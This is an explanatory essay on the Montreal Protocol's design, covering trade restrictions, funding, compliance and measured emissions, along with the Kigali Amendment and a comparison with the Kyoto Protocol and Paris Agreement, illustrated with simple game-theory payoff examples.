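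By the EPA's figures, the United States would have got back about $65 for every dollar it spent acting alone, whereas a state in the 100-state example gets back only 0.3 for every 1 it spends. The United States therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma over its own emissions, although it stood to gain another $2.2 trillion if other countries took part. India would have had less reason to act, because most people's darker skin gave them more protection against skin cancer and the government had more urgent uses for its money.

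### Counting the cuts

The treaty originally covered five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Developed countries had to freeze their CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then reduce them by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They had to freeze halons from 1992. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

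The limits apply to both production and consumption. Governments calculate consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If the treaty had limited only production, producing countries could have kept the reduced supply for their own customers and left importers short. If it had limited only consumption, factories could have gone on producing for countries outside the treaty.

Some of the chemicals are more harmful than others, so governments multiply the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does relative to the same weight of CFC-11. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (potential 0.8) in 1986. Its weighted total was 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 tonnes, so a 50% cut would limit it to 700. It could meet the limit by giving up CFC-113 and using 300 fewer tonnes of CFC-11, or by any other combination that came to 700.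 Each country could therefore start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

The negotiators also made concessions to particular states. The Soviet Union could count factories it was already building under its economic plan, and members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly. Producers could exceed their limits by 10%, and later 15%, of their 1986 output to supply developing countries or take over production from closed plants. But Article 18 barred states from joining with reservations.

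### Starting the treaty and tightening it

The Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. The United States used about a third and the European Community nearly as much, so the treaty could hardly start without either. Each could therefore ratify without fear of having to make cuts while the other did not. The United States ratified in April 1988, the Community and several of its members ratified together on 16 December, and the treaty took effect on schedule.

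Article 6 requires expert panels to review the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years. Governments use the panels' reports to decide whether to tighten the limits. They can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but the original text also allowed adoption by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990, they replaced the consumption requirement with one for separate majorities of developed and developing countries. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after they are notified, without ratification.

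Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, so participation in amendments lags behind participation in the Protocol itself. By September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992.

The parties used both procedures often in the first decade:

| Chemicals | First limit for developed countries | Developed countries' phase-out date, as of 1997 | Developing countries' phase-out date, as of 1997 |
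|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | 50% cut by 1998 | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Main halons | Freeze | End of 1993 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 85% cut by 1995 | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Freeze in 1993 | End of 1995 | 2015 |
| HCFCs, used as CFC substitutes | Freeze from 1996 | 2030 | 2040 |

No party has a veto like those in the Security Council, but the parties have nearly always decided by consensus. An outvoted government can leave the Protocol after four years by giving a year's notice. Majority voting has probably worked because governments seldom faced a demand that they strongly opposed, especially as substitutes became cheaper. In 1989, DuPont expected HCFCs to replace 30% of CFC use by 2000 and methods that needed no similar chemical to replace 32%. In 1993, it expected HCFCs to replace 11% and the other methods 49%. Some electronics manufacturers saved money by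 redesigning their products so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

Expert advice did not always determine which controls governments adopted. In 1997, the technology panel saw no significant obstacle to applying the same stricter controls on the pesticide methyl bromide in developed and developing countries. But governments chose to phase it out by 2005 in developed countries and by 2015 in developing ones.

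### Trade with countries outside

Article 4 restricts trade with states that have not joined. The OECD describes how the parties applied its main provisions:

| Goods | What the treaty provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | Ban on imports from non-parties from 1990 and on exports by developing countries from 1993 | The parties extended the export ban to all members |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | A list of products, then a ban on imports from non-parties | The ban took effect by 1993 |
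| Products made with them, such as electronics | A study of whether a ban was feasible | The parties dropped the idea in 1993 because the chemicals often left no detectable trace |

The treaty also put pressure on exporters. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty when it calculated its own consumption. Suppose it made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to such a country. Its consumption had counted as 70 tonnes under the old rule but counted as 100 under the new one, so it had to use less at home, stop the exports or persuade the buyer to join.

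A state that has not joined can avoid the trade restrictions if it obeys the limits and reports its data. The parties therefore penalise outsiders for polluting, not simply for refusing to sign. Under the current text on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* page, a party that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for trade in it. Bans on imports from selected countries could conflict with world trade rules, but no government had brought a dispute over them by 1997.

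South Korea provides the best evidence that the trade restrictions changed a government's decision. Its factories supplied 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the United States and Europe might have closed their markets to goods made with CFCs. That threat mattered most to its electronics industry, although the parties never carried it out. South Korea joined the protocol in 1992. Its government also had other reasons to join, including public concern about the ozone layer and the prospect of technical help.

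### A tipping point among 100 states

Adding a trade ban to the 100-state example shows how such restrictions can draw more states into a treaty. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each state loses 0.025 for every state it can no longer trade with.

Let *k* be the number of members after one more state joins. As before, the new member pays 1 to cut its pollution and gains 0.3 from the cut. It regains trade with the other *k* − 1 members but loses trade with the 100 − *k* states still outside. The change in its payoff is therefore

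0.3 − 1 + 0.025[(*k* − 1) − (100 − *k*)] = 0.3 − 1 + 0.025(2*k* − 101).

| Members, including the new one (*k*) | Change from trade | Total change for the new member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.475 | −3.175 |
| 50 | −0.025 | −0.725 |
| 64 | 0.675 | −0.025 |
| 65 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 2.475 | 1.775 |

A state gains by joining once 64 others have joined, and the gain grows with each additional member. If states expect the treaty to fail, none of them joins, because an early member would lose most of its trade. If they expect it to succeed, all 100 join, and each gets 29, compared with the 27.225 it would get by leaving.

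A minimum-participation clause can rule out the bad outcome. If the treaty takes effect only when 65 states have ratified it, a state that ratifies early loses nothing while it waits. Once the 65th has ratified, every member does better by staying and every outsider does better by joining. Because the trade ban deters free riding, the clause only has to assure states that enough others will join. The earlier clause, which required all 100 states, relied on a threat to abandon the treaty.

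The OECD identifies the same "accelerator factor" in the real treaty, because each new party left outsiders with a smaller market. The Protocol's threshold of two-thirds of consumption assured early members that the largest users would be bound, but there is no evidence that the negotiators calculated it as a tipping point. Real countries also differ much more than those in the example, so the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile would have varied from country to country.

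### When the threat is believable

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. With 99 states inside the treaty, cutting off the last one leaves each member worse off by 0.025. If the holdout still will not join and the ban does not affect pollution, the members would do better to resume trade, so a holdout that foresees this can ignore the threat.

Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because the restrictions prevented leakage, the movement of polluting production to countries outside a treaty. In the example, every member loses 0.3 whenever leakage undoes one state's cut. If each member loses 0.025 from banning trade with an outsider, the ban is worth imposing when it prevents leakage equal to more than one-twelfth of one state's cut, even if the outsider never joins.

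The threat to restrict trade with non-members cost members little. The restrictions applied to only a few chemicals and products, and members were going to give up the chemicals anyway. Companies that had invested in substitutes, many of which had also made CFCs, had reason to welcome a ban on competing imports. By contrast, a state that stopped trading with Italy in 1935 lost business that its competitors could pick up.

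A harsher threat of trade restrictions would not necessarily have been more effective. Barrett notes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that a country may retaliate if it considers a treaty unfair. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-parties from January 1990, when South Korea, India and China were still outside the Protocol, so Barrett's statement that the restrictions never had to be imposed is too strong if taken literally. But all three countries had joined by the time the ban on products containing CFCs took effect.

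### The money that brought India in

Rich countries did most of the original bargaining and used most of the CFCs. Article 5 gave a developing country ten extra years to meet each limit if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. Its consumption could grow during those ten years, but not above that level.

This left a large gap in the treaty. In 1986, India used 2,390 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by their ozone-depleting potential. That was about 3 grams per person, compared with roughly 1.5 kilograms in the United States. India could have joined the treaty and still increased its use a hundredfold. If India and China had both reached the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have added more than 500,000 tonnes a year, while halving consumption in the United States and the European Community would have saved only about 350,000.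 Such rapid growth was unlikely, but hundreds of millions of people could expect to buy their first refrigerator in the coming decades.

Most developing countries stayed out at first. India and China said that they had done little to cause the problem and would join only if rich countries provided enough money. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, also wanted access to the substitute technologies, which Western companies controlled. The United States opposed creating a new fund until shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990.

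In London, the parties set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning what they spend on compliance beyond what they would have spent anyway. Developed countries contribute according to the UN's scale of dues. The parties set an initial budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million for the accession of India and China. They also amended Article 5 to state that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on receiving the money and technology. India and other developing countries had asked for technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the rich countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions".

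China joined in 1991 and India in June 1992. The timing and terms suggest that money was decisive for India, although the trade rules also gave it a reason to join, since its CFC producers risked losing export markets. The ten-year delay meant that India did not have to cut consumption immediately, and its consumption nearly tripled between 1986 and 1994.

The 100-state example shows how payments and trade restrictions can reinforce each other. Suppose 60 states suffer so much from the pollution that they would join regardless. The next four would lose 0.175, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.025 by joining, or 0.4 in total. If the members compensate them, the 65th state and all those after it gain by joining without payment. Once everyone has joined, the four compensated states would stay without the money. Side payments alone failed in the original example because a paying member could gain by leaving,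 but here it would lose its trade. In the OECD's similar account of what happened, the Fund brought in India and China, and the trade restrictions then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else.

Developing and developed countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves the Fund's projects, so neither group can outvote the other. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the work, such as converting refrigerator factories and training government ozone officers. Projects were slow to receive money in the early years, but 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved programmes in 1995 had committed to finishing before their 2010 deadline.

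According to Barrett, governments had paid $2.27 billion into the Fund by July 2007. Its budgets have grown since the 1990s, partly because the 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

| Years | Budget, not adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | $240 million |
| 1994–96 | $510 million |
| 1997–99 | $540 million |
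| 2024–26 | $965 million |
| 2027–29 | $695 million |

The figure for 2024 to 2026 was a record, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's technology and economics panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. On 7 November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, just over half of the panel's lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier budgets. Governments may have judged that the Fund should first spend what it already held, but less money could slow the work on HFCs.

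### What happens when a country breaks the rules

The negotiators of 1987 could not agree on how to deal with violations and left the matter to later meetings. The resulting procedure relies mainly on helping countries comply. Any party can report a concern about another, the secretariat can raise a case, and a government can report itself. An Implementation Committee of ten parties looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the treaty. Patrick Széll, a British lawyer who helped create the procedure, explained that its drafters feared governments would become defensive if they felt they were on trial.

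The procedure depends on governments to report their own data. They have nine months after the end of each year to do so, but 38 countries had still not sent their 1995 figures by August 1997.

Russia was the most serious early case. It had inherited the Soviet Union's large CFC industry, and in 1995 its government told the other parties that it could not stop production by the 1 January 1996 deadline. Several other former communist countries had similar problems. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund because it was not classed as a developing country, so the parties supported aid from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund.

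They also wanted Russia to stop its surplus chemicals from reaching the black market. Smugglers were trading an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs and similar chemicals a year worldwide, and some disguised new CFCs as recycled ones. From July 1996, Russia allowed exports only to developing countries that had joined the Protocol and to other former Soviet republics. In 1997, the parties agreed to require licences for all imports and exports. They also banned exports of recycled supplies of a chemical from any country that was still producing it after that country's deadline.

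Russia missed its deadline by nearly five years. The World Bank and a group of donor governments arranged to pay its factories to close, and the factories stopped making CFCs in December 2000. Export limits and aid both contributed, but Russia's CFC use had already fallen by three-quarters between 1986 and 1993, as the Soviet economy declined and then collapsed. Its government was also short of money and willing to admit the breach. The procedure might have achieved much less against a large producer that concealed its output or saw no reason to stop.

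## How much of the ozone recovery the treaty caused

By 2026, governments had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because it still contains CFCs released decades ago. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the level of these substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

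The UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the latest full one, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In 2025, NOAA and NASA expected Antarctic ozone to recover in the late 2060s, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). A year later, they expected it to recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

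The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) attributes the large 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. If ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

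Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues separated the effect of ozone-depleting chemicals from that of the weather in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They used climate models to work out how ozone should recover, month by month and at each altitude, if the decline in these chemicals were the cause. They then looked for that pattern in satellite measurements from 2005 onwards and checked whether natural variation could have produced it. By 2018, the match was close enough for them to attribute the recovery mainly to the chemicals' decline with 95% confidence. Their method cannot show why countries stopped making the chemicals.

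### Would countries have stopped anyway?

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997) that the early cuts in CFC emissions were largely voluntary, and that the treaty mostly formalized what governments were already prepared to do. They studied changes in emissions in about sixty countries between 1986 and 1989. The Protocol required only a freeze from mid-1989, but many countries had already made large cuts. The pattern of cuts also fitted a model in which each country acts in its own interest, given what the others do. For example, richer countries, which could better afford to protect the ozone layer, cut more.

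This fits Barrett's view that a ban was worth having for each industrial country on its own. But the early cuts could also have been a response to the treaty. Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, in the middle of the period Murdoch and Sandler studied, and companies that expected limits had reason to start cutting before those limits took effect. On the other hand, European governments, which had wanted only a freeze, may have changed their minds because of the new evidence of 1988 and not because of the treaty.

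The treaty's effect is easier to see after 1989. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett credits it with bringing in countries that would otherwise have stayed out and with stopping production from moving to them. If developing countries used 15% of the world's CFCs in 1986 and, without a treaty, had increased their use by 8% a year, they would have reached the world's 1986 total in about 25 years, even if every rich country had stopped completely. Instead, China closed its main CFC factories in 2007 under an agreement in which the Multilateral Fund paid $150 million for the closures.

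The treaty also gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes. Eugenie Dugoua tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting patents and scientific articles about possible CFC substitutes. After 1987, the number of these patents and articles grew much faster than the number about other hazardous air pollutants. National laws might have had a similar effect, but a company would have had to guess which countries would pass them.

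### Simulating a world without controls

The largest claims for the Protocol come from "world avoided" studies. Researchers run a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and climate twice, once with the actual history of ozone-depleting chemicals and once with emissions that keep growing, usually by 3% a year. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the damage avoided.

In a simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), unrestricted growth in ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs destroyed 17% of the world's ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Sunburn-causing radiation in the northern summer more than doubled. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) used weather records and found that, without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and a hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and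 the extra ultraviolet light would have harmed plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that these two effects together would have warmed the world by another 2.5°C by 2100.

The chemistry in these studies is well tested, but the assumption that emissions would keep growing by 3% a year is not realistic. At that rate, emissions double in about 23 years and grow tenfold in 78. The simulations therefore assume that no government restricts CFCs and no consumer gives up spray cans, even as skin cancer rises sharply. Americans had already done both in the 1970s. The studies measure the benefit of ending the use of these chemicals, which is probably much larger than the benefit of the treaty itself.

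The EPA's 1988 figures allow a rough estimate of the treaty's effect. They imply that the United States would have gained 38% of its expected benefit by making the Protocol's cuts alone. If it would have made those cuts without a treaty, the treaty accounts for the other 62%. That share would be smaller if some other countries would also have acted without a treaty, and larger if unilateral cuts would have moved production abroad.

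### What the air revealed

Scientists can measure the air to check the production figures that governments report. Sunlight destroys about one fifty-second of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. If the atmosphere holds about 5.5 million tonnes, it loses about 106,000 tonnes in a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, factories and old equipment must have released the other 56,000, and a fall of 35,000 would mean they had released 71,000.

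Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues found such a slowdown in 2018. Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, yet emissions in 2014–16 were about 13,000 tonnes a year (25%) higher than in 2002–12. Releases from old refrigerators and foam could not easily explain the rise, so someone was probably making the chemical illegally. That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

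Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan record higher concentrations of CFC-11 when the wind brings polluted air from eastern China. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models to trace that air back to its source. They calculated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for 40–60% of the global increase, and no station was in the right place to locate the rest.

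The Chinese government inspected foam makers and tightened enforcement, although it reported finding only small amounts of illegal CFC-11. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the increase. The other parties asked China for information but did not suspend any of its rights under the treaty. Publicity may have been enough because the government had little to gain from protecting small foam companies and had the power to close them.

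Publicity has worked less well for HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. It does not damage ozone, but a tonne of it warms the climate more over a century than 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. China and India reported that their factories were destroying most of it, but Kieran Stanley and colleagues found in 2020 that emissions had reached a record high.

| Chemical | What reports or assumptions implied | What researchers estimated |
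|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Almost no production since 2006 | 13,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions in 2014–16 |
| HFC-23 | An 87% fall in emissions from 2014 to 2017 | A record 15,900 tonnes emitted in 2018 |
| Feedstocks | Leakage of 0.5% of production | Leakage of about 3.6% of production from 2024 to 2100 |

In November 2026, the parties were still discussing the gap between reported and measured HFC-23. They asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Existing stations are scarcest in the global South. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

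Air measurements are also a poor guide to smuggling, because they show where someone released a chemical, not who sold it. In the 1990s, a heavy American tax on CFCs made smuggling profitable, since developing countries could still produce them legally. Import and export licences helped, and the incentive to smuggle faded as those countries stopped production and old equipment wore out. Illegal trade in controlled chemicals continues, though, and in 2026 governments again failed to agree on further measures against it.

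### The uses governments exempted

The treaty permits some of the remaining damage. When developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no affordable replacement. The Protocol allows "critical use" exemptions in such cases, and the United States obtained one for 2005 that covered about 37% of its 1991 consumption. Its exemptions shrank to under 1% over the following decade as growers found alternatives. The treaty still does not limit the use of methyl bromide to treat goods in quarantine or before shipment.

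Feedstocks are now a larger problem. Factories turn these chemicals into other products, such as plastics and newer refrigerants. Negotiators left them out of the limits, assuming that hardly any would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. For every million tonnes produced, 0.5% leakage releases 5,000 tonnes, and 3.6% leakage releases 36,000. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

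If nothing changes, Reimann and colleagues expect the middle latitudes to recover in around 2073, about seven years later than they otherwise would. The UN assessment gives a date of 2040, probably because it refers to ozone, while the study refers to the chlorine and bromine that destroy it. Outside the polar regions, ozone can recover before chlorine and bromine levels do because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction. The treaty's methods could readily limit feedstock emissions, but this would impose costs on a growing industry.

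### The Kigali Amendment

Replacing CFCs with HFCs protected ozone at some cost to the climate. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce HFCs under the Protocol, on different schedules:

| Countries | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
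| India, the Gulf states and a few others | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

At least 164 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, according to Carbon News. Iran has not, and Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that Iran's representative blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. In Kigali, the Ozone Secretariat's head gave a higher figure of one degree, which also counts savings from more efficient cooling equipment.

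Most governments joined even though the amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not joined does not start until 2033. They may have been anticipating the ban, but money and industry support also mattered. American chemical companies had developed replacements and lobbied for the amendment, which the US Senate approved by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. It is too early to judge compliance, since most developing countries have only had to freeze their use and India does not yet face a limit.

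### Was ozone an easy problem?

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre called the Protocol's experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular" in the title of a 2000 article. She credited its design, especially the flexible limits and the help for developing countries, but doubted that the design would work as well on other problems. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit from selling the replacements. Rich countries also had a strong interest in acting because their citizens feared skin cancer.

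Much in the Protocol's record supports her. Governments made generous exceptions for methyl bromide, where farmers bore the costs and had no new product to sell. They have yet to limit feedstocks, which the chemical industry increasingly depends on. The EPA also expected a far better return from acting alone than most governments can expect when they consider a treaty.

The ozone problem did not look easy to the negotiators in 1986. It became easier partly because the treaty created a market for substitutes and paid for new factories in poorer countries. The Kigali Amendment, which cuts HFCs, also weakens the argument that only fear of skin cancer could have produced such cuts, because reducing HFCs benefits the climate and does almost nothing for the ozone layer. But HFCs are a small group of industrial products from the same companies that made CFCs, so the amendment tests whether the treaty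 can deal with a different kind of damage, not whether it can deal with a very different industry.

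## The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas, comes mostly from burning coal, oil and gas, which supply most of the world's energy. Unlike the makers of CFCs, oil companies have no clear advantage in selling the alternatives. But the climate, like the ozone layer, depends on the total emissions of all countries, and negotiators began with the method that had worked for ozone.

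### What Kyoto borrowed and what it left out

Over 150 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, it prepared the way for later agreements without limiting anyone's emissions. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) says that so many countries ratified it quickly because it set no such limits. Unilateral pledges achieved little. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% between 1988 and 2005, and none did.

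The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 added targets and dates. Industrial countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–12, with individual targets such as a 7% cut for the United States and a 6% cut for Japan. The treaty also had a minimum-participation clause, under which it would take effect when 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that together produced 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

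Other features of the ozone treaty were missing, as Barrett pointed out in 2008:

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | Same final limits as rich countries, but later | No limits |
| Duration of the cuts | Permanent | Five years |
| What the limits cover | Production and consumption | Emissions inside each country |
| Trade with outsiders | Restrictions on the controlled chemicals and some products | No restrictions |
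| Help for poorer countries | A fund that pays the extra cost of complying | Sale of credits from individual projects |

Power stations last 40 or 50 years, so an emissions limit that covered only five years gave companies little reason to build cleaner ones. Because only domestic emissions counted, a country could also meet its limit by importing steel instead of making it.

The sale of credits sometimes rewarded pollution. Factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produced HFC-23 as a by-product, and they could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying the HFC-23 as from selling the refrigerant. They therefore had reason to make more of both. Barrett cites an estimate that rich countries could have saved €4.6 billion by paying for the destruction directly, which would have cost less than €100 million.

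Kyoto's penalties were weak as well. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period or refuse to take part. Barrett contrasts this with a 2003 dispute in which the United States dropped illegal steel tariffs because the European Union was about to tax American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a punishment the United States could not veto.

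### The United States and Canada

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound only industrial countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The minimum-participation clause was supposed to assure members of one another's participation, but after the American refusal it gave the remaining countries bargaining power that helped them weaken the treaty. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by countries that had produced 55% of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and Russia 17.5%, which left only 46.5% for the rest. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils before they would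 ratify. Russia ratified in 2004, and the treaty took effect the following February. Russia gave up little, since its emissions in 2005 were still 29% below its limit after the collapse of Soviet industry, and it could sell the unused allowance.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but by 2005 they were 25% above them. In December 2011, its government announced that Canada would leave the protocol, saying that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty.

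### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries still fully bound by the Kyoto Protocol had complied with it, nine of them with the help of credits or permits from abroad. But most former communist countries did not have to do anything new to comply, because their emissions had fallen for economic reasons.

In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that the protocol reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7%, but they found no reduction when they counted the carbon released in making imported goods. Countries that accept limits may already care more about the environment, so to try to isolate the treaty's effect, the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept them. Membership reflects a willingness to join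 international agreements but should not affect emissions directly.

Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) instead compared individual countries with weighted combinations of countries without emissions limits, and found little sign of an effect. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a related method and again estimated a reduction of about 7%. Even the favourable studies cover countries with a shrinking share of the world's emissions. Sunstein cites a projection by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. According to a 2007 study that Barrett cites, the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to, because CFCs also warm the climate.

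### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein uses Nordhaus and Boyer's figures to explain why the United States led on ozone and refused on climate. They are in billions of 1990 dollars:

| | United States, if all parties comply | United States acting alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 12 | 0 | 96 |
| Costs | 325 | 325 | 338 |
| Net benefits | −313 | −325 | −242 |

Under Kyoto, the United States would have got back about 4 cents for every dollar it spent, while acting alone on ozone would have returned about $65 per dollar. The countries with the largest emissions also expected some of the smallest losses. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9% of its national income and Africa 3.9%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%, while Russia would gain. Sunstein calls these figures highly speculative, and Nordhaus and Boyer thought catastrophic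 warming would hurt the United States and China equally badly.

The costs depended on how countries made the cuts. If they could have traded permits worldwide, including with developing countries, the American cost would have fallen to $91 billion and the world's to $59 billion, less than the $96 billion benefit.

Estimates of the damage have changed even more. In 1998, Barrett wrote that most estimates were in the same range as the expected cost of meeting Kyoto's targets efficiently, which was $14 to $23 per ton of carbon, or about $4 to $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2022, Kevin Rennert and colleagues put the damage at $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, partly because they gave more weight to the future. After adjusting for inflation, their estimate is roughly twenty to thirty times as high. If the benefits in the table rose 25-fold, the world would receive $2.4 trillion in benefits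 at a cost of $338 billion. The United States would receive $300 billion, still slightly less than its cost of $325 billion. This scaling is crude, but it suggests that the higher estimates strengthen the case for a treaty far more than the case for any one country to act alone.

### Pledge and review

After Kyoto, governments stopped trying to negotiate limits for each country. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years. The countries' shared aim is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement obliges governments to make pledges but not to fulfil them, and its compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

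The pledges fall far short of the goal. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the latest figures from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which compare emissions with their 2025 level:

| Year | Cut needed to exceed 1.5°C by as little as possible | Cut if countries fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

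In its 2026 report, UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* gave a range of 2.3–2.5°C for fulfilled pledges. A co-author of the 2026 report attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

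The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It withdrew in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, joining Iran, Libya and Yemen outside the agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It is also the first country to move to leave the framework convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. It gave notice on 27 February 2026. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the country was still a member in December 2026.

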